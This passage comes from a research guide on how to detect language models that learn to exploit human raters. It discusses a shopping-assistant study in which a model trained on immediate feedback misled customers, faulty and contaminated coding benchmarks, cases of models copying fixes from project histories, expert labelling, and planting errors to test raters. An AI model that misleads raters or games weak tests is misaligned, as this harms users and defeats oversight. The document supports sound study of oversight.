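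The human study had 200 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and ten scenarios drawn at random from a test set of 1,200. In each scenario, ten people used one model and ten used the other. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about that feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and they read answers the model had written in advance. After a second round of questions, they bought a product or declined, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

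Liang and colleagues also calculated each participant's true utility. It is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gets 0.8.

| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
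| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A study that stopped at the first rating would have found the two models equally good, because the difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with 100 people per model. For the model trained on immediate feedback, customers who gave higher first ratings were not reliably better off, since these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47).

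Revealing the outcome gives participants information that doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistant was. Each participant also gives two ratings, so differences between groups of participants can't explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. However, a customer who ignored an honest warning would be disappointed too, so a study should also compare the assistant's claims with the product table to show that it misled people. People who bought nothing received no new information, so their second rating couldn't show whether the assistant had wrongly put them off a good product.

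The study shows that the two kinds of training led to different results for customers. It has no group that used the original Llama-3-8b, so it can't show that training on immediate feedback made the model worse. Training on hindsight might have made it better instead. On a separate benchmark in the same paper, which tests whether a model makes things up, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the model trained on hindsight 0.50. Nearly all of the gap between the trained models came from the improvement in the hindsight model. In tests with simulated customers, true utility did fall during training on immediate feedback. A third group of 100 participants using the original model would have settled whether training on immediate feedback also made results worse for people.

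Even with such a group, the key would cover only one required feature and the price. Participants didn't choose the requirement and didn't take the product home, so the study can't measure whether the advice suited what they wanted.

### When tests give the wrong verdict

Automatic tests can reject correct code and accept wrong code. Both faults have turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and tests based on the human fix determine whether its solution works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each.

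*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) was too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

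In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one human fix dealt with three separate bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

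In a study of exploitation, overly strict tests reject working programs, so raters who approve those programs appear to have been fooled. This matters more as models improve, because faulty problems make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, which leaves about 95 failures, not many more than the 82 or so faulty problems. The two groups don't fully overlap, but a study that took its wrong outputs from such a model could mostly be measuring errors in the tests.

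OpenAI audited problems that a model had trouble solving. This works well for finding strict tests but poorly for finding weak ones, which have to be found by examining programs that pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written fixes. Some objections were only about style, but in other cases the code didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else.

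METR also had them review solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution. A model can still submit a wrong solution to such a problem.

Weak tests can hide exploitation. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are wrong and that raters approve 12 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. The tests miss 10 of the wrong programs. Raters tend to overlook the same unusual inputs as the people who write tests, so they approve 8 of those 10. The measured false positive rate is then 4 out of 30, or 13%. If training shifts more errors to inputs that neither raters nor tests check, approval and measured correctness will rise together, and the model will appear to have improved.

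The replacement for a faulty benchmark may also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. A study that relies on automated checks may therefore underestimate this fault.

### Keeping the key out of training

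Contamination occurs when a model encounters test questions or their answers during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three models from different developers had memorized problems from SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not, drawing on the release notes of a later version of the software.

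A model that has memorized answers appears more capable than it is and produces fewer wrong outputs to study. If it memorized them before preference training, the versions from before and after that training have the same advantage, so memorization distorts a comparison between them less. If the questions were in the preference-training data, only the later version benefits, and the resulting rise in correctness can hide a simultaneous rise in exploitation.

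The most damaging mistake is to use the answer key as the reward. Training then favours whatever the key marks as correct, even when the key is wrong. A model rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests may write code that handles those inputs but fails on others, and the same tests can't detect these failures. Researchers should keep the evaluation questions and their tests out of the training data and the reward. They also shouldn't use them to choose which version of the model to study.

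OpenAI advises password-protecting published test sets and strictly filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that identify test files. Researchers also need to know who already has the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and has access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50. Those 50 would be the safer choice for a study of an OpenAI model.

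Models can also look up answers during the test. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later project history, which contains the human fix. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from such histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

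*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published ranking should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions. In a study of exploitation, the second score would be the false positive rate without the suspect questions. If the rate rises on the full set after training but not on the clean subset, and the subset is large enough to show a rise, faults in the answer key are a more likely explanation than exploitation.

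## Getting reliable expert labels

A medical answer or a business plan has no answer key or test suite, so experts have to supply the reference labels. These labels can serve as a standard only if the experts know more than the raters or have more time to check, and if they don't tend to make the same mistakes as the raters.

### Re-grading the outputs

The experts should not be people who gave the feedback that trained the model, because the errors the model still makes are likely to be ones those people miss.

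Experts should re-grade a random sample of outputs from each version of the model, including outputs that raters rejected. If experts re-grade only approved outputs, researchers can find wrong answers that raters approved but can't measure how often raters approve correct ones.

Experts shouldn't know which model produced an output or what the raters thought of it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled work by people and AI models. The OpenAI team removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, which can reveal the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Researchers can check how well the blinding worked by asking experts to guess the source of each output.

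Experts also need time and access to sources. Comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each on average. By contrast, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, didn't require reviewers to verify answers that would take more than five minutes to work out. Experts may look things up and run code, but they shouldn't ask a chatbot whether the output is correct, because the label would then partly reflect a model's judgment.

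At least two experts should label each output without conferring and write down the specific error they found. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most experiments on supervising AI check whether judges reach the right yes-or-no verdict, but few check whether they found the real flaw. An expert who rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary mistake has labelled it correctly by luck. An adjudicator can catch such cases by checking the experts' written reasons.

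The adjudicator is a further expert who settles disagreements. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a given character, used one to audit its answer key. Three experts who had not helped to build the test answered 176 questions with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two did on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and confirmed the key every time. However, this expert compared the keyed answer with the alternatives, so the final check was not blind. The evidence is stronger when the adjudicator sees only the conflicting reasons and does not know which verdict matches the existing label.

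Experts should also be able to answer "cannot tell". Researchers can then calculate the false positive rate twice, counting the outputs that received this answer first as right and then as wrong.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two experts give the same label. It can be high by chance if most outputs are right. Suppose two experts label 100 outputs. Both call 70 right, both call 10 wrong, and they disagree about the other 20, with each expert calling ten of those right. Raw agreement is 80%. Each expert calls 80% of the outputs right, so two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the experts achieved:

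κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had agreed that 40 outputs were right and 40 were wrong, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. Kappa can therefore fall after training just because the model gives fewer wrong answers, so a study should also report raw agreement.

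Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the example, the two experts gave 160 "right" labels and 40 "wrong" ones. Two of these labels drawn at random differ 32.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.322, or 0.38. For two experts and a yes-or-no label, alpha is nearly the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more experts, with missing labels, and with rating scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

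Low agreement often means that the instructions are unclear. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) labelled errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. When two of the researchers first labelled 20 answers separately, their agreement was only 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for any number of labellers. They discussed their differences, merged overlapping categories and sharpened definitions until they reached 0.83 on 20 new answers. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, though, because two experts can share a misconception.

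### How often experts agree

Experts agree only modestly, even under good conditions. In GDPval, two professionals comparing the same piece of work with a human's agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing between the two pieces by coin toss would give 50%. The professionals were picking the better piece, and many considered style and layout, so a study of exploitation should ask experts about correctness separately.

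In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, doctors judge whether a model's response meets a written criterion, such as seeking missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa is only about 0.36.

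Missing information was the clearest source of disagreement. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Researchers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying missing facts or dropping vague questions, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would help even less, because differences between individual doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

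No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how consistent each doctor was. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. Experimenters could measure how consistent experts are by having them label a few outputs again some weeks later.

Experts also disagree about questions that are meant to have a single answer. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. The remaining disagreements come from both bad questions and expert errors, so one expert's answer is not a reliable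 answer key. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour with web access. The GPQA Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Questions like these suit a study of exploitation because experts can confirm the answers but ordinary raters struggle to.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how selecting questions by difficulty can concentrate errors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe keeping only questions that leading models failed. A model that answers correctly appears to fail if the answer key is wrong, so this filter favours questions with wrong keys. Zhai, Wang and colleagues later audited all 2,500 public questions in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 as written, revised 1,143 and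 left 689 undecided. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The auditors used models' solutions as supporting evidence, which may have moved some answers towards those models typically give, but experts made the final decisions.

### Ratings compared with expert labels

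Two studies from 2023 show how much ordinary judges can miss. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer cautiously, assertively or with no special tone. Crowdworkers were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia and marked factual errors. The researchers then labelled a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
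|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the crowdworkers' labels, an assertive tone halved the number of errors, but the researchers' labels show no such improvement. If these rates hold for the full set, the crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the cautious outputs with errors and 91% of the assertive ones, even if every error they reported was real.

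The expert data in this comparison is weak. The researchers labelled about 60 outputs for each rate, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also expected assertive answers to mislead people, and they could see the tone of the outputs they were labelling. Outside experts with no stake in the hypothesis would have been better judges.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' general impression of an answer affects their verdicts on specific qualities. Crowdworkers marked answers that belonged to a different question as less factual, even though the mismatch made them irrelevant, not less factual. Experts may make the same mistake, which is another reason to ask them about correctness separately from overall quality.

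Kabir and colleagues examined 517 answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. The labelling took 216 hours of work, or about 25 minutes per answer. In a separate test, 12 programmers overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed about five on average. The 39% is a rough estimate even for the models of that time, because most of the programmers were students and the figure comes from only a few dozen judgements.

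The 52% also depends on a strict standard, under which a single factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error made an answer incorrect. A programmer who approved a working solution with one misused term would count as having missed an error. Researchers should decide before grading starts how serious an error must be to make an output wrong, and give raters and experts the same rule.

### How label errors distort the result

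Even labels with purely random errors can make a harmless change in a model look like exploitation. Let p be the share of outputs that are truly right and e the share of labels that are flipped at random. As before, H is the share of right outputs that raters approve and F is the false positive rate. The outputs labelled wrong are then a mixture of wrong outputs and mislabelled right ones. The share of right outputs among them is

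w = pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

and the study measures

measured F = (1 − w)F + wH

Suppose that raters always approve 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and that 10% of labels are flipped. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Truly right outputs | Outputs labelled wrong | Of these, actually right | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 35% |
| 800 | 260 | 80 | 45% |
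| 900 | 180 | 90 | 55% |

As a model improves, it produces fewer wrong outputs and more right ones that experts can mislabel as wrong. If training raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%, the raters' measured false positive rate rises by ten points even though the raters have not changed. Their measured sensitivity also falls from about 1.06 to 0.91, although their true sensitivity stays at 1.37.

Wen and colleagues' method of comparing only questions that both versions got wrong reduces the distortion from labelling mistakes in some cases. A mistake in a two-option answer key marks both versions' right answers to that question as wrong, so the remaining set contains the same share of mislabelled answers for each version. The distortion remains if experts label each output separately and make unrelated mistakes.

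#### Correcting for label errors

To estimate the error rate, a second expert can independently label a random subsample. If both experts make errors at rate e and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on a share d = 2e(1 − e) of the outputs. This gives

e = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2

Disagreement on 18% of outputs therefore implies an error rate, e, of 10%. If m is the share of outputs labelled as right, the share that are actually right is p = (m − e) / (1 − 2e). For the model that is right 80% of the time, m is 74%, and the formula recovers p = 80%.

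The study can now calculate w, which is 31%, and the share of wrong outputs among those labelled right, v = (1 − p)e / m, which is 2.7%. The corrected false positive rate is

F = [(1 − v) × measured F − w × measured H] / (1 − w − v)

where measured H is the approval rate among outputs labelled right, here 78.6%. With a measured F of 45.4%, the formula returns the true 30%.

This method fails if the same persuasive answers often mislead both experts, because they then agree on a wrong label and e comes out too low. A safer method is to have a panel thoroughly check a random sample of the outputs labelled wrong and another of those labelled right, and count w and v directly. The panel should do this for each version of the model, since training may change how often experts err.

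The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the panel checks 100 outputs labelled wrong and finds that 31 are right, the 95% confidence interval for w is about 22% to 40%. The corrected false positive rate could be anywhere from 22% to 36%, even if everything else were known exactly. The formula also holds only if raters treat mislabelled outputs like any others. If experts and raters find the same outputs confusing, some distortion will remain.

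### When experts are fooled or outmatched

A model that has learned to persuade raters may also persuade experts, and researchers can't detect this from agreement statistics if it persuades all of them. Experts can guard against this by working out their own answer before they read the model's, as the HEART-Bench and GPQA experts did, so that their verdict doesn't depend on the model's argument. This becomes expensive for long pieces of work, so researchers may reserve it for a subsample and check whether experts who read the output first approve more answers than those who answer first. Researchers can also plant errors to test both the experts and the raters.

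Taking more care and time doesn't make expert labels reliable if the model knows more than the expert. Suppose an expert answers 90% of two-option questions correctly, the model answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 14% of the questions, and the model will be right in about two-thirds of those cases. Most of the outputs the expert marked as wrong would then be right, and raters who approved them would appear to have been fooled.

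Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use experts who each know only part of the subject. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. For each question, researchers pick one of the K options at random and ask a specialist in that option whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives what they call a complementary label, which identifies a wrong option instead of the right one.

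Among questions with complementary labels, let q be the share on which the model avoided the option that was ruled out. Its accuracy can then be estimated as

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Complementary labels carry less information, so matching the precision of n ordinary labels requires n × [1 + (K − 2)/A] complementary labels, almost four times as many in this example.

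The method can also provide a false positive rate. If the model chose an option that a specialist correctly ruled out, its answer is wrong. The researchers pick the option at random, so every wrong answer has the same chance of being caught this way, one in four when there are four options. The caught answers are therefore a representative sample of all wrong answers, and the share that raters approved estimates F without anyone knowing the right answers. This requires questions with at least three options that divide neatly among specialists, which excludes most essays and advice.

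Partial expertise is less useful for free-form work. A statistician who finds a fatal mistake in the analysis can label a medical report wrong, but would also need to know whether the medicine is sound to label it right. An output should count as right only if competent experts have approved every part.

### Model graders as a substitute

Language models can grade thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs for one, and some look almost as good as people when judged by average agreement. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than professionals agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against 6,200 physician verdicts from HealthBench before using it as a grader. The model achieved a macro-F1 of 0.707,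 a score that averages its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Borgohain and Mariathas report that doctors score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

These averages show that a model grader can roughly replace one additional doctor, but not that it can identify which doctors were wrong, which is what a reference label is for. They can also hide errors that favour particular models. GDPval's grader agreed less well with professionals when it judged strong models from OpenAI, which also made the grader. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better work by people.

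Researchers dispute how much of this is favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies confused favouritism with the difficulty of the question. A model that answered a question wrongly probably also finds it hard to judge, and may pick its own wrong answer because it is unsure. To separate the two effects, they let a model choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count only the difference in how often the model chose the wrong answer in the two cases as self-preference.

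In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Some models still favoured their own answers. On a set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

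For a study of exploitation, it hardly matters why a grader mislabels an answer. On the reading questions from QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning and showed no self-preference after the correction. Reference labels from such a grader would still be wrong about a third of the time on these answers because the questions are hard for the model. Using a different model as the grader removes self-preference but not this problem, since the same questions are often hard for both models. A grader trained on human approval may also favor confident-sounding answers, as the raters do.

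Model graders are more useful for finding outputs that experts should examine. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question in Humanity's Last Exam eight times, and treated large disagreements with the answer key as a warning sign. If a study needs model labels for all its outputs, experts should check a random sample from each version of the model so that researchers can estimate w and v separately before and after training.

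## Planting errors to test raters

Expert labels are expensive, and experts may overlook the same errors as raters. Researchers can reduce both problems by planting errors in outputs. They then know what the errors are and can measure how often raters notice them.

### Building the test

Researchers start with outputs that experts have checked and judged correct. Someone who knows the subject adds one flaw to some of them and records where it is, why it is wrong and how serious it is. A second person confirms that the flaw is real and that the rest of the output is still correct. The unchanged outputs serve as controls. Raters see both kinds in random order, and no rater sees two versions of the same output, because comparing them would reveal the change. Raters judge each output and explain any rejection. A grader then compares their explanations with the record of planted flaws.

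Skipping the second person's check can ruin the results. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI models that review chip designs, most models at first seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one source. All of these misses came from three items with a fault in the answer key. On the other items, nine of the twelve models missed nothing.

Counting false alarms requires controls. The chip reviewers caught about 98% of the bugs that researchers had planted, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. Without controls, they would have looked almost perfect. A reviewer can also find more errors by complaining more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviews with more claims were more likely to mention any given bug and also more likely to contain a trivial complaint.

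A complaint about a control may be right, because experts can miss flaws when they first check the outputs. Experts should therefore examine these complaints before anyone counts them as false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in ten research papers, but did not measure false alarms because it had no such check.

If researchers also train on the ratings, they must remove the planted outputs from the training data. Otherwise, every planted flaw that raters approve trains the reward model to give that flaw higher scores.

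### Rejecting an output and naming its flaw

Raters, like experts, can reject a flawed output without noticing the flaw. Suppose that raters reject 44 of 100 outputs with planted flaws and 20 of 100 controls, and that they name the planted flaw in 30 of the 44. They therefore reject 14 of the 70 outputs whose flaw they don't name. That is 20%, the same rate as for the controls, so they probably reject those 14 for unrelated reasons. The detection rate is 30%, and the rejection rate of 44% overstates how often the raters notice the planted flaws.

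In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues scored separately whether raters could tell that something was wrong and whether they could identify the error. Language models made some of the errors unprompted, while experts or models wrote others on purpose. In one task, experts read an argument about whether a Python program was correct and judged whether the argument was sound. They scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. But they identified what was wrong in only 59.6% of the flawed arguments, and in only 26.4% of those that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. On medical questions, a single clinician identified the error in 34.4% of 160 flawed answers.

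Some of this gap comes from the scoring. People can describe the same error differently or disagree about where it begins. For 191 science questions, experts had written a flawed solution to go with a correct one. The researchers showed both versions to OpenAI's model o3 and asked for the first error in the flawed one. Its answer matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance how closely a description must match the planted error, and have two people grade the explanations without knowing which condition they came from.

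Detection also depends on how large the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. The overall detection rate depends on the mix of error sizes, so studies should report detection separately for each size and type of error.

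### Misleading summaries and tampered code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had OpenAI's contractors summarise one aspect of a long passage twice, once honestly and once with a serious, hard-to-spot flaw. In one misleading summary, soldiers came to take a girl's mother instead of her father. The writers also noted the criticism that a careful reader should make. Other contractors then listed every criticism they could think of, with no time limit. Half of them saw up to eight model-written criticisms.

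Contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives 50%. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, which implies roughly 80 to 100 summaries per condition. The 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The help didn't lead contractors to make many more invalid criticisms. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without.

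The unassisted contractors missed almost three-quarters of the flaws, even though their only task was to find them. But the writers had tried to make the flaws hard to find, so the result doesn't measure the share of a model's ordinary errors that raters miss.

McAleese and colleagues used a similar method for code. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. One contractor changed a function that makes several separate lists so that it returned the same list several times, so editing one list edits them all. The researchers told contractors to make sure an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

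Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. A rater scored each review from 1 to 7 on how clearly it pointed out the specific bug. Raters agreed more on this score than on whether a review was thorough or petty. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper gives the exact catch rates only in a chart. It attributes the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

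### Swapping raters' own choices

Researchers can also plant an error in the record of a rater's judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychological test of choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

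Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% detection rate probably understates what people noticed. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen; criticising the response did not count. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported none during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The confidence interval of about 6 to 14% is also too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent even though the 18 detections came from 11 people.

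The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other. Many may also have had no strong preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The study is therefore evidence that a rater's written justification can't confirm that the rater made the recorded choice, but it provides little evidence about whether raters notice factual errors in an output in front of them.

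### Estimating how many errors raters missed

Software testers use planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose that researchers plant 40 flaws in a set of outputs. Raters find 24 of them, or 60%, along with 30 natural flaws that the model made itself. If raters find natural flaws at the same rate, then

estimated natural flaws = natural flaws found / share of planted flaws found = 30 / 0.60 = 50

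The raters have therefore missed an estimated 20 natural flaws. With only 40 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be from about 45% to 74%, so the total number of natural flaws could be from about 41 to 67. This method requires outputs that still contain their natural flaws, whereas the basic test starts with sound outputs.

The estimate assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Rater exploitation breaks this assumption, because training rewards the model for flaws that raters miss and penalises it for flaws they catch. Suppose raters find 60% of the planted flaws and 30 natural ones. The estimate would then be 50 natural flaws in total, with 20 missed. If raters actually find only 30% of natural flaws, the total is 100 and they have missed 70.

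Error seeding can even make exploitation look like progress. Suppose raters find 90% of obvious flaws and 30% of hidden ones, and half of the 40 planted flaws are obvious and half are hidden. Suppose also that after training, the number of natural flaws is the same but more of them are hidden.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious natural flaws | 25 | 10 |
| Hidden natural flaws | 25 | 40 |
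| Natural flaws that raters find | 30 | 21 |
| Estimated natural flaws | 50 | 35 |
| Estimated flaws missed | 20 | 14 |
| Flaws actually missed | 20 | 29 |

The estimate shows fewer flaws and fewer misses, while raters actually miss nearly half as many again as before.

Estimating each type of flaw separately would give the correct total in this example. After training, raters find 9 obvious and 12 hidden flaws, and 9/0.9 + 12/0.3 = 50. But researchers can only do this for types of flaw they thought to plant. If the model has learned to produce a type that raters never notice, the estimate leaves out all of those flaws. Omissions may be such a type. All the AI systems tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* struggled to notice when something was missing from a paper.

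#### Planted and natural errors compared

*RTLReviewBench* compared planted bugs with natural ones, which other language models had made, in the same 42 chip designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed a total of 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. An error-seeding estimate based on the planted bugs would have predicted about 9 missed natural bugs, a third of the true number. The planted bugs were probably easier to catch because each changed one visible symbol, while the natural bugs were part of code generated to look right.

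By contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught, so it left out the bugs that exploitation would produce.

CriticGPT was also used to look for natural errors in ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no criticism to read rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers were different, and some criticisms may have misled people. Still, the gap suggests that a second rater often misses the same errors as the first, so adding raters may not reveal them.

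### How planting changes the raters' task

#### Visible seams

Inserting an error can leave signs of editing, such as a change of tone or a sentence that no longer follows from the one before. A rater may then notice the edit without understanding the error. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people checked 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers, and gave lower ratings for how well the text flowed around them.

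Researchers can make harmless edits to some of the controls, for example by rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning. If raters complain about these more often than about untouched controls, they are reacting to the editing itself. Saunders and colleagues avoided traces of editing by having people write whole misleading summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tampered code, and small models did poorly, which suggests the tampering left no simple clues.

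Planted errors that look natural may still differ from the errors a model makes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 machine-made faulty programs for students' work. Yet 68% of the machine-made bugs were faults in conditions or boundaries, while students' mistakes were more varied. Researchers should first collect errors that the model under study makes, then plant similar ones in similar proportions.

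#### Raters who expect errors

People who know that some outputs contain planted errors will look harder than usual. The contractors in Saunders et al. had to search for flaws, and those in McAleese et al. were reviewing code, so raters who only score each answer may find fewer errors than either group. Researchers can measure ordinary vigilance by planting errors in normal rating work without telling the raters. This involves some deception, so researchers should explain it afterwards, as Wu did, and let participants withdraw their data.

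#### Rare errors

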